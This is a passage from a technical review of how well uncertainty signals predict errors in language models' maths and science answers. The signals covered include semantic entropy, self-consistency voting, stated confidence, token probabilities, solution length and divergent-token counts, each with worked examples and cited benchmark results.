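For answers in words, Vashurin and colleagues used a small language model to estimate how likely each answer in a pair is to imply the other and how likely it is to contradict it. They grouped two answers together if implication was more likely than contradiction in both directions. The rule assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, but the model's judgements don't guarantee this. For the STARD10 question, "a lipid carrier" might match "a protein found in the liver", which might match "a liver enzyme", although a carrier and an enzyme do different jobs.

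Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, object that entropy depends only on the groups' sizes and ignores how far apart their answers are. They are concerned with training models, where a near miss and a hopeless attempt have different effects. Distance matters less to someone who only wants to know whether 18 is right, since 17 and 26 are both wrong.

### The same scores on trivia and word problems

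Vashurin and colleagues tested many methods on factual and mathematical questions, using two base models, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B. For both models, the PRR of semantic entropy on GSM8K fell between its values on two sets of open-ended questions, TriviaQA and CoQA, the second of which has conversational questions about a passage. With Stable LM 2, the PRR was 0.53 on TriviaQA, 0.40 on GSM8K and 0.26 on CoQA. With Mistral, it was 0.58, 0.48 and 0.29. The comparison is rough because another model graded the factual answers by how well they matched the reference, while GSM8K answers were simply right or wrong.

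The two kinds of question differ more clearly in what grouping by meaning contributes. This table gives the PRR of four scores, all computed from repeated samples:

| Score | Stable LM 2, TriviaQA | Stable LM 2, GSM8K | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy without grouping | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Number of meaning groups | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
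| Word overlap between samples | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

Grouping the sampled answers raised the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) of entropy by 0.06 or 0.07 on TriviaQA. On GSM8K, it raised PRR by 0.03 for one model and lowered it by 0.01 for the other, and the number of groups predicted errors poorly.

This probably happened because the program grouped whole solutions instead of final answers. Reference solutions in GSM8K average about 129 tokens, while TriviaQA answers average about four. Two correct solutions to the egg problem can use different steps and end up in different groups, and a solution that ends in 26 may share most of its sentences with one that ends in 18. These results are therefore weak evidence about voting on extracted answers.

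### Combining agreement with stated confidence

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared final answers directly in models that write long chains of thought. Sampling such models takes a lot of compute. In Althoubi's tests, switching on reasoning multiplied the average output of two Qwen3 models by 4.5, to about 6,300 tokens per solution, so a method that needs two samples has a large practical advantage over one that needs ten.

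Del and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Their 17 tasks included three mathematical ones: GSM8K, 60 AIME problems and the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. Each sample ended in an answer and a confidence. For $K$ samples, of which $n$ gave the majority answer $\hat{a}$, they averaged the vote share and the mean confidence $c_i$ stated by the samples that gave that answer:

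$$\text{combined score} = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{K} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,a_i=\hat{a}} c_i.$$

If two runs on the egg problem both give 18, with confidences of 95% and 85%, the score is (1 + 0.90)/2 = 0.95. If both give 26, with confidences of 70% and 60%, the score is (1 + 0.65)/2 ≈ 0.83. If one run gives 18 with 90% confidence and the other gives 26, a random draw breaks the tie, and the score is (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.70 if the draw selects 18.

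The table shows the AUROC averaged over the three models and the tasks in each field:

| Score | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Self-consistency, two samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Self-consistency, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
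| Combined, eight samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In every field, the combined score with two samples beat either of its parts with eight. Part of the reason is that two samples can only agree or disagree, which leaves many questions tied on self-consistency. If the samples agree on a share $s_{+}$ of the questions that the model gets right and a share $s_{-}$ of those it gets wrong, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s_{+}-s_{-}}{2}.$$

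The figure of 0.706 in mathematics therefore means that agreement was 41 percentage points more common on right answers than on wrong ones. In the humanities, the difference was 27 points. Stated confidence then separates questions with the same level of agreement, as it does for the scores of 0.95 and 0.83 above.

Part of the improvement over a single stated confidence is due to a weak prompt. The main experiment asked the models to reflect on their certainty. When Del and colleagues compared prompts, that prompt had an AUROC of 0.694 on mathematics, while a plain request for an answer and a confidence had 0.732. Using the plain request would reduce the 13-point gain by about 4 points.

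Mathematics had the highest average, but AIME accounts for much of its lead. With two samples, the combined score reached 0.895 on AIME, 0.855 on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions and 0.777 on GSM8K. Without AIME, the mathematics average would be 0.82 with two samples and 0.86 with eight, close to the 0.80 and 0.82 of the other sciences. Two other MMLU-Pro subjects had two-sample scores similar to that of MMLU-Pro mathematics. Engineering reached 0.865, and business, which the study counts among the humanities, reached 0.843. Law reached 0.654. Exam questions in engineering and business often require calculations, so the advantage may come more from having a computable answer than from the subject.

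Every task except GSM8K and AIME was multiple-choice, which raises the possibility that guessing explains the weaker results. A lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one, so guessing limits the AUROC of any confidence score. Althoubi derives the limit for a model with accuracy $a$ on questions where a random guess is right with probability $g$. If the model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, then

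$$k = \frac{a-g}{1-g}, \qquad \text{maximum AUROC} = \frac{k}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-k)\,g}{a}.$$

At an accuracy of 50%, the maximum is 0.83 with four options and 0.94 with the ten options of MMLU-Pro. Guessing therefore has too small an effect to explain the result in law.

Del and colleagues measured only discrimination, so a combined score of 0.83 does not mean that the answer has an 83% chance of being right. The AIME figures are also uncertain. For gpt-oss-20b, the AUROC of one stated confidence was 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.21. That standard deviation understates the uncertainty, because the researchers used the same questions each time and redrew solutions from a pool of ten per question. With eight samples, any two draws share at least six solutions, which makes the results look more stable than they are.

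### When every sample makes the same mistake

Suppose a model overlooks the baking in the egg problem on 95% of its runs and gives 26, while the correct answer, 18, has a probability of 0.03 and 14 has a probability of 0.02. The chance that ten samples all give 26 is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they do, the self-consistency is 1 and the entropy is 0, the same as for a problem the model always solves. The epistemic uncertainty is −ln 0.03, or 3.5 nats, but we can't detect it from the samples.

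Drawing more samples makes the wrong vote more secure. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, describe this with the vote margin, the probability of the right answer $y^*$ minus that of the most common wrong one:

$$\Delta = p(y^*) - \max_{a \neq y^*} p(a).$$

When the margin is positive, the error rate of a vote falls towards zero as samples are added. When it is negative, the chance of a correct vote falls towards zero. If the leading wrong answer has probability $u$ and the right one has probability $v$, the chance that a vote over $b$ samples is correct is at most

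$$\bigl(1-(\sqrt{u}-\sqrt{v})^2\bigr)^b.$$

If 26 has a probability of 0.7 and 18 has 0.2, a vote over 50 samples is right less than 0.03% of the time.

Li and Long measured how often the margin is negative by drawing nine solutions to each MATH-500 problem from GPT-4.1 mini and from Qwen2.5-7B. A wrong answer was the most common on 28.4% of the problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for Qwen. For each model, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of the problems. In the remaining cases, 21% to 22% of the problems, none of the nine solutions reached the right answer.

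These rates are probably too high for current models. The experiment limited solutions to 1,024 tokens, so some may have been cut off before reaching an answer. Althoubi allowed 32,768 tokens and used a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Voting over eight solutions gave wrong answers on 10.6% of the MATH-500 problems without reasoning and 3.6% with it.

A strong model may make few errors but repeat many of them. In Del and colleagues' experiment, self-consistency for Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K had an AUROC of only 0.570 with two samples and 0.597 with eight. By the formula above, two samples agreed only 14 percentage points more often on right answers than on wrong ones. For example, if they agreed on 98% of the right answers, they would have agreed on 84% of the wrong ones. Mistakes in the answer key could contribute, because a model that always answers a question correctly would count as consistently wrong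 if the key is wrong.

How reassuring a unanimous vote should be depends on the difficulty of the questions. Suppose all ten samples agree on 85% of the problems that a model gets right and on 30% of those it gets wrong. If the model solves 90% of the problems, a unanimous answer is right with probability

$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.85}{0.90 \times 0.85 + 0.10 \times 0.30} \approx 0.96.$$

If the model solves only 40% of a harder set, the same calculation gives 0.65. A developer can measure these rates on problems with known answers, but may have to measure them again when the problems become harder. The correction can also raise the confidence estimate, since the vote shares of base models on GSM8K were too low.

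### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in size and training as well as solution length, so it is hard to tell whether reasoning itself causes repeated errors. Althoubi avoided this problem by testing Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. Including comparisons with other models, the study covers 74,944 samples, eight for each problem.

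Its main measure is the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If $n$ of the samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, this chance is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For example, suppose the correct answer is 18, and eight samples give 18 twice, 26 four times, and 14 and 12 once each. Six samples are wrong, so $C$ = (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. If all six wrong samples gave 26, $C$ would be 1. The table shows the average $C$ over problems with at least two wrong samples. AMC is an American school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a difficult subset of GPQA.

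| Test | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The chance of repeating a wrong answer rose in all ten comparisons. The values in the multiple-choice rows are higher partly because those questions have few wrong options, so they aren't evidence that models repeat scientific errors more often than mathematical ones.

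With reasoning, a model also errs on fewer and harder problems, which could by itself explain the rise. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The chance still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, with a median increase of 0.124. The consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single result, since only three of the nine confidence intervals exclude zero. The comparisons also share the same two models.

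One possible explanation is that reasoning corrects arithmetic slips, which vary from run to run, but leaves misreadings and false assumptions, which a model tends to repeat. The experiment did not sort errors by type, so it can't confirm this.

Voting on the model's answers remained useful with reasoning because reasoning greatly reduced the number of errors. On AIME, the share of problems on which the 8-billion-parameter model got fewer than half of its samples right fell from 80% without reasoning to 17% with it. Agreement also remained a good signal on MATH-500, although reasoning lowered its AUROC for this model from 0.952 to 0.918. On the other four tests together, reasoning lowered it from 0.869 to 0.805. The larger model showed the same pattern, though AUROC did not fall on every test.

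On some tests, a single solution can provide almost as much information as agreement among many. Across the eight models in Althoubi's study, solution length alone predicted correctness on MATH-500 with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93, with longer solutions more likely to be wrong. Length performed worse on the other tests for every model, and its performance usually dropped more than agreement's did.

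Althoubi also tried giving confident solutions more weight in the vote. None of 280 combinations of method, model and test improved significantly on a plain majority, because the weights changed the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases. This is compatible with the success of Del and colleagues' combined score, which estimates how far to trust the winning answer but never changes it. The two studies also used different signals. Althoubi's included token probabilities, solution length and the model's check of its own answer, but not a confidence percentage stated by the model. A learned combination of six of Althoubi's signals did no better than agreement alone on new tests.

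### Voting on hard science questions

Repeated errors are especially common when a question supplies attractive wrong answers. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew at least 64 samples from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, then compared the accuracy of one random sample with that of a vote over 64.

Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. For example, if a model picks the right option 30% of the time and one wrong option 45% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost never be right. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on other questions were larger.

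High agreement was a poor sign of correctness. When at least three quarters of the samples chose the same option, that option was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and Llama's single answers were barely better than that, so its result mainly shows that a model can give consistent answers without knowing the subject. These rates should not be applied to free-answer calculations, because GPQA supplies wrong options designed to be plausible and those calculations have none.

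Larger models also repeat their errors. Bahuguna cites a test in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about 90% of financial questions correctly. Of their errors, 60% had an agreement of at least 0.8 across different wordings of the question.

Agreement among samples can still save computation. Bahuguna accepted an answer if at least six of Qwen's first eight samples agreed and otherwise drew all 64, which gave nearly the same accuracy with 37% fewer samples. On GSM8K, Li and Long stopped sampling from Qwen2.5-7B once an answer led by three votes or after nine samples, and matched the accuracy of a 17-sample vote with 21% of the tokens. These rules reproduce the result of a larger vote, including its errors.

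### Scientific questions with long answers

Müller and colleagues compare calculation with other kinds of question more directly. They found that vote shares were well calibrated across seven datasets, three with numerical answers and four with multiple-choice answers. The average response ranged from 286 tokens on SVAMP to 2,403 on GPQA, and reasoning models averaged more than 4,000 on SciBench.

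For multiple-choice questions, the model was shown each option separately and asked whether it was correct. This prevents a preference for option A from looking like agreement, but it also means the vote is over yes-or-no judgements, and all wrong judgements about the same option agree. When the answer is a number, wrong answers can differ from one another, so voting has more chance to expose errors in a calculation.

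Stated confidence performed much worse. Instruction-tuned models used only a few values, mostly high ones, and the calibration plots showed no relationship between those values and accuracy. OpenAI's gpt-oss models did better on GPQA and SciBench. This may explain why Del and colleagues found stated confidence useful, since they tested one of these models and two other reasoning models. Their two-sample method would gain little from stated confidence if a model gave 95% for nearly every answer.

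Repeated errors are also hard to detect in open-ended factual answers. Tan and colleagues (2025), whose results Althoubi summarizes, drew 15 samples per question and separated errors where every sample had the same meaning from errors where the meaning varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting the errors that varied and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, for those that did not vary. Disagreement is easier to recognize and interpret when a problem has one correct number, but comparing samples still misses the error if a model misreads the egg problem in the same way every time.

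## Token probabilities measured along a solution

Repeated sampling multiplies the compute needed for an answer, and it can't detect an error that the model makes on every run. Token probabilities from a single solution take almost no extra compute, and they might indicate uncertainty even when every run ends in the same number. But a low probability in the middle of a solution can mean that a result may be wrong, or only that the model had several good ways to continue.

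### Why the final answer's probability is too high

Once a model has written 13 × 2 = 26 for the egg problem, the probability of its final answer no longer reflects any doubt about how to account for the eggs used in baking. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* that correcting for this exactly would require averaging over every sequence of reasoning steps the model could have written, and there are far too many to compute.

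On GPQA Diamond, Bahuguna found that the median entropy of Qwen2.5-7B's answer token was zero to four decimal places. Probability was just as concentrated on one option in solutions that contradicted the majority answer, where the chosen option beat the next-best one by a median of at least 20.4 nats, or odds of about 780 million to one. These results come from one model on multiple-choice science questions, but a written derivation should determine a numerical answer in much the same way.

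Across questions, this margin exceeded 10 nats slightly more often for correct answers (82%) than for wrong ones (76%), but the difference disappeared among solutions to the same question. The answer token may therefore help identify hard questions, but it can't show which of two conflicting solutions to believe. Li and colleagues also compared answers to different questions. In their tests of nine models with up to 9 billion parameters, the answer's probability after the working had an AUROC of 0.74 on MATH and 0.61 on GSM8K.

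Reasoning can reverse the sign of the weight given to an answer's probability when predicting whether the answer is correct. Althoubi fitted a linear formula that predicts correctness from six signals, one of which was the log-probability of the answer tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the weight on this signal was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. With reasoning on, a higher answer probability therefore lowered the formula's prediction of correctness when the other five signals were held fixed. This is weaker evidence of a reversal than finding that wrong answers tended to have higher probabilities than correct ones. For Qwen3-32B the weight was negative in both modes, and Althoubi claims a reversal only for the smaller model.

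### Asking for the answer without working

A model that answers immediately has no working to fix its answer, but it also hasn't done the calculation. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, asked four models for short answers to the roughly 12,000 multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro and computed the entropy of the answer tokens. A larger model labelled how much reasoning each question needed. The table shows the AUROC for predicting errors:

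| Questions | Phi-4 | Mistral 24B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Law | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Little reasoning needed | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Much reasoning needed | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.73 |

Sychev and colleagues conclude that entropy predicts errors well on questions that test knowledge and poorly on questions that require reasoning. For every model, it did predict errors less well in mathematics than in biology. But for three of the four models it did even worse in law, and it worked as well for Qwen 72B on mathematics as for Phi-4 on biology, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the subject. Uncertainty about mathematics can sometimes be detected even when a model answers without working through the problem. Podolak and Verma got an AUROC of 0.86 from ten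 short answers on problems where the model had to supply its own number.

Token entropy can also work better on mathematics than on factual questions. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured it over the written response of a 14-billion-parameter model and obtained an AUROC of 0.724 on GSM8K but only 0.52 on TruthfulQA. A GSM8K response includes intermediate steps where uncertainty can appear, whereas a model can state a common misconception fluently from the first word. Whether entropy suits mathematics therefore depends on where in the output it is measured.

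### Averaging over every token

The length-normalized likelihood of a solution is the geometric mean of its token probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$:

$$C = (p_1\,p_2 \cdots p_T)^{1/T}.$$

Averaging hides a single doubtful result. If all 200 tokens of a solution have a probability of 0.98, the score is 0.980. If one of them is a number with a probability of only 0.2, the score falls to 0.972.

Bahuguna's solutions averaged 602 tokens, with a mean entropy of 0.2232 nats per token. Leaving out the answer token raised the mean only to 0.2237. Bahuguna concludes that the average measures the fluency of the prose. That conclusion goes too far for a calculation, because the other tokens include every intermediate result as well as the surrounding words.

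The tokens leading up to the answer contain information that the answer token lacks. *REWIND* (2026) sampled 20 solutions to each MATH-500 problem from a math-specialized 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem and found that the wrong ones had higher mean entropy on 88% of the problems. Over all responses, mean entropy distinguished right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.746.

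The choice of tokens can matter a great deal. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), the average probability of all of Mistral 7B's output tokens had an AUROC of 0.67 on TriviaQA and 0.41 on mathematics, the latter worse than guessing. The lowest probability among the tokens of the exact answer reached 0.80 and 0.78, respectively. Answer tokens can therefore be informative. A model may still be unsure of a digit if it works out part of a number while writing it.

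### Solution length as a signal

The unnormalized product of the token probabilities ranks solutions better than their mean does, although it is useless as an estimate of the probability that a solution is correct. In Li and colleagues' tests on MATH, the product had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the mean. Wrong solutions were longer, and every extra token lowers the product, so they tended to score lower. The advantage shrank where right and wrong solutions had similar lengths.

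Across four benchmarks in *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong solution was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, though the two length distributions overlapped heavily. Althoubi found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.757 to 0.965 on free-response mathematics and 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Siddartha Devic and colleagues had earlier attributed the usefulness of length to reasoning training, but Althoubi found no advantage for reasoning models on MATH-500. Their average AUROC was 0.872, compared with 0.878 for the other models, and Gemma 3 27B, which had no reasoning training, scored highest. Althoubi suggests that length works best where solutions vary widely in length, as in competition mathematics.

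Solution length partly measures how hard a problem is. It can't locate an error, and it penalizes correct solutions that take a longer route. Its AUROC in Althoubi's tests was 0.08 to 0.22 lower outside MATH-500, depending on the model.

Other signals can predict correctness largely because they track solution length. The number of words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's solutions predicted correctness on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 once Althoubi removed the effect of length. *U-Space* lengthened solutions without adding relevant information, while keeping the question and answer fixed. Some uncertainty scores rose and others fell, depending on how they combined the tokens. The AUROC of a new token-based score therefore means little without a comparison with length.

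### Selecting the tokens that lead to the answer

Li and colleagues' method, UQAC, tries to separate the calculation from the prose. It uses attention weights, which govern how much each earlier token contributes when the network predicts the next one. Starting from the answer, it picks up to three earlier tokens with the most attention, then repeats the search from those until it finds no new ones in the working. For the egg problem, it would ideally go from 18 back to 9 and 2, from 9 to 13 and 4, and from 13 to 16 and 3. The basic score multiplies the probabilities of the selected tokens $S$, including the answer:

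$$C_{\mathrm{UQAC}} = \prod_{t \in S} p_t.$$

If these seven numbers each have a probability of 0.97, the score is their product, 0.81, regardless of how many words surround them. A second version keeps up to ten tokens from the working that are most similar to the answer in the network's output. A third adds up the probabilities of variants that replace one selected token with another plausible one.

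Scoring only the numbers removes uncertainty about phrasing but not about which solution route the model will take. Suppose the model is equally likely to start with 16 − 3 or with 3 + 4. The token "16" then has a probability of about 0.5, which nearly halves the score even if both routes reliably end in 18. Adding up the probabilities of variants doesn't fix this, because that method changes one token and leaves the rest alone. Replacing "16" with "3" would give "3 − 3 = 13", which has almost no probability, instead of the solution that starts with 3 + 4.

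The version with at most ten tokens had an ECE of 0.28 on GSM8K and 0.22 on MATH, against 0.48 and 0.44 for the answer's probability after the working. It ranked answers no better, with the same AUROC on GSM8K (0.61) and a lower one on MATH (0.68 against 0.74). Self-consistency over five samples reached AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.80 but took much more computation. Li and colleagues computed all these figures on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a constant confidence of 50% would have had an ECE of zero.

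### Counting the tokens where two models disagree

*Probability is Not Enough* tests whether UQAC's probabilities matter by keeping the tokens UQAC selected but replacing each one's probability with the average over the whole solution. A further variant uses one constant $c$ for every solution by the same model on the same dataset, so the score becomes $c^{|S|}$, where $|S|$ is the number of selected tokens. This score was generally better calibrated than the original across the Qwen2.5 models, so the gain in calibration evidently didn't require the probabilities of the selected tokens.

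The paper therefore proposes a method based on a different count, Divergent Token Confidence (DTC). One model writes a solution, and a smaller model from the same family reads it. At each position, DTC compares the two models' next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = H\!\left(\frac{P+Q}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(P) - \frac{1}{2}H(Q).$$

The divergence, measured in bits, is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Suppose the first model gives the number 13 a probability of 0.95 and 12 a probability of 0.05. If the second model reverses these probabilities, the divergence is 0.71. If it gives each number 0.5, the divergence is only 0.21. A token counts as divergent if the divergence there exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set for each model family on 100 training problems. For Qwen2.5, the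 threshold is 0.50.

DTC converts the number of divergent tokens $m$ into a confidence in one of two ways:

$$C_{\mathrm{lin}} = \max(0.95 - 0.09\,m,\; 0.05), \qquad C_{\mathrm{prod}} = \bar{p}^{\,m+4},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the mean token probability of the solution. With three divergent tokens and a mean of 0.95, the linear version gives 0.68 and the product version 0.70.

The main test used eight models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MATH-500, the 2023 AMC and the 2024 and 2025 AIME. These are the averages:

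| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length-normalized likelihood | 39.3% | 0.738 |
| Mean token probability | 42.4% | 0.727 |
| One minus mean token entropy | 32.7% | 0.732 |
| Stated confidence | 35.0% | 0.735 |
| UQAC | 30.8% | 0.616 |
| UQAC with the solution's mean probability | 23.6% | 0.667 |
| DTC, linear | 13.0% | 0.753 |
| DTC, product | 13.2% | 0.808 |
| Process reward model | 18.1% | 0.904 |

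The process reward model ranked solutions far better than any other method. Its average ECE was higher because of the hardest problems, the two AIME sets, where its ECE was about 27%, compared with 16% for linear DTC. On MATH-500 its ECE was about 8%, compared with 11% for linear DTC. Rescaling can correct the ECE but not the ranking, so the process reward model is the better starting point for someone who can fit the rescaling on problems with known answers.

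Here too, the ECE comes from equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which flatters any method that moves overconfident scores towards the middle. It also says little about calibration in use. Suppose that answers with a confidence of 80% are right four times in five in the balanced set, which is odds of 4 to 1. In the original set, where the model's accuracy is $a$, the odds become

$$4 \times \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

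About 97% of these answers would be right for Gemma 3 27B on MATH-500, where its accuracy is 89.2%, but only about 37% would be right for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME, where its accuracy is 12.6%. A fixed formula that converts the count to a confidence can't be calibrated in both cases.

Two models have more chances to disagree in a longer solution, so the researchers also divided the count of divergent tokens by the solution's length. On MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from at least 97% with no divergent tokens to below 30% with eleven or more. When they sorted solutions by the ratio instead, accuracy fell from about the same level in the lowest tenth to around 50% in the highest. Length therefore explains some of the count's success, but not all of it. For Gemma 3 27B on MATH-500, the count had an AUROC of 0.879, while length alone reached 0.929 in Althoubi's experiment, which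 allowed longer solutions.

The count includes both doubtful results and arbitrary choices of wording or method. If one model assigns high probability to "so" and the other to "therefore", the divergence is 0.71, the same as for the conflict between 13 and 12. The threshold excludes positions where both models assign substantial probability to several continuations, which removes some harmless choices of method. Sorting the remaining divergent tokens into numbers, methods and wording would show how many concern results.

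DTC can also score models whose token probabilities are hidden, by having two outside models read the solution. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on four recent contests, stated confidence had an average ECE of 40% and an AUROC of 0.837. Raising the stated confidence to the power $m+4$ lowered the ECE to 7% and left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.839. The count $m$ therefore mostly corrected the scale of the confidence scores and added little information about which answers were wrong.

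The same experiment may help explain why the distribution prompt did badly on olympiad problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved the problem in 57.5% of attempts when it was not asked for its confidence, 51.5% when asked for a single confidence value, and 49.1% when asked for a verbalized distribution. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed no such loss, so the effect of asking for confidence seems to depend on the model.

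### The shape of uncertainty over time

Averages and counts discard the order of the tokens. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) kept some of that order by treating uncertainty as a curve over the course of the solution. They measured three quantities at each token. The first is the entropy of the next-token distribution. The second is $p_t(1-p_t)$, where $p_t$ is the probability of the chosen token, and it is greatest when $p_t$ is one half. The third is an estimate of how strongly the token's probability depends on the network's exact weights. They repeated the three measurements for the eventual final answer instead of the next token.

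The researchers summarized each of the six curves by its early, middle and late averages, its slope and how closely it follows a straight line. They trained a classifier on these 30 features, separately for each model and dataset. On GSM8K, logistic regression reached an AUROC between 0.727 and 0.807 for five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles, the AUROC ranged from 0.799 for Llama 3.1 to 0.519 for Qwen2.5, which had the best result on GSM8K. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct solutions than in incorrect ones.

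The curves for the final answer should be less sensitive to wording and route than the curves for the next token, because they concern where the solution will end. However, they predicted errors slightly less well. Each question had only one solution, so the classifier may also have learned to recognize hard questions. It reached an AUROC of 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens, but the reference solutions average about 129 tokens, so 300 tokens may not be very early in a short solution.

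Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, found a similar pattern in reasoning models on the 2024 AIME. Correct solutions had more frequent and larger drops in token entropy, while incorrect ones more often stayed uncertain. This fits the distinction between routes and results, because a model choosing between two good methods should be uncertain only briefly, while a model that does not know how to proceed may stay uncertain. But settling on a wrong method also produces a drop, so Jiang and colleagues describe the drops as signs of commitment that cannot validate a step by themselves.

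### When falling entropy should track correctness

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, state the condition under which growing certainty is good news. They use the entropy of the final answer given the solution so far, which avoids penalizing a choice between routes that lead to the same answer. Let $c_{\le k}$ be the solution up to step $k$, and $a^*$ the correct answer. Step $k$ lowers the answer entropy by $\delta_k$ and raises the log-probability of the correct answer by $\Delta_k$:

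$$\delta_k = H(A \mid x, c_{<k}) - H(A \mid x, c_{\le k}), \qquad \Delta_k = \ln\frac{p(a^* \mid x, c_{\le k})}{p(a^* \mid x, c_{<k})}.$$

The stepwise informativeness assumption requires that, among the steps that lower entropy, the correct answer gains on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k \mid \delta_k > 0] > 0.$$

Falling entropy doesn't guarantee that a model is getting closer to the right answer. Suppose the right answer is 18 and the model is evenly split between 18 and 26. It then writes 13 × 2 and becomes 98% certain of 26. The entropy over the two answers falls from 0.69 to 0.10 nats, while the probability of the right answer falls from 0.5 to 0.02.

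Whether the assumption holds depends on what happens after a bad step. A success probability of 0.8 is an average over the steps the model might write next, so good steps can raise it only if bad steps lower it. If bad steps leave the model's probability split about evenly between 18 and 26, entropy rises after them and falls only after good steps, so the assumption holds. If good steps put 99% probability on 18 and bad steps put 99% on 26, entropy falls after both, the average of $\Delta_k$ is about −0.68, and the assumption fails.

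Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that pretraining gives no reason to expect certainty to track correctness, because it rewards predictable text whether or not it is correct. Training on correct solutions, or with rewards for correct answers, should create that link. They tested this on 16 models by measuring answer entropy at several points in each solution and correlating it with $-\ln p(a^*)$, where $p(a^*)$ is the probability of the correct answer. A positive correlation means that the correct answer tended to gain probability as entropy fell. The MATH problems came from the benchmark's algebra section.

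| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.315 | −0.393 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.755 | 0.487 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.783 | 0.288 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruction-tuned | 0.867 | 0.726 |
| DeepSeek R1, distilled to 7B | 0.795 | −0.775 |

Instruction tuning raised the correlation in both pairs, as predicted, but the base Qwen model already had a strong correlation on GSM8K. On MATH, the correlation was negative for nine of the 16 models, so these models tended to become more certain as their chance of success fell. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute this to problems that exceed the models' abilities. That seems a poor explanation for the distilled R1 model, which was trained for reasoning but had the most negative correlation. A limit on solution length could have contributed, because the experiment treated all unreadable outputs as the same "null"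 answer, and a model that repeatedly hit the limit before answering would have appeared increasingly certain of that answer.

These correlations don't test the assumption, which is about individual steps. Measuring answer entropy partway through a solution also requires the model to complete the solution many times from that point, so it loses the advantage of token probabilities, which take little extra compute.

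## Judging the correctness of each step

A process reward model learns from labelled solutions and then scores each step of a new solution in a single pass, so it doesn't need the repeated completions that answer entropy requires. In the comparison with divergent tokens, such a model ranked solutions better than any other method. But its score can mean either the probability that the step is correct or the probability of success from that step onwards.

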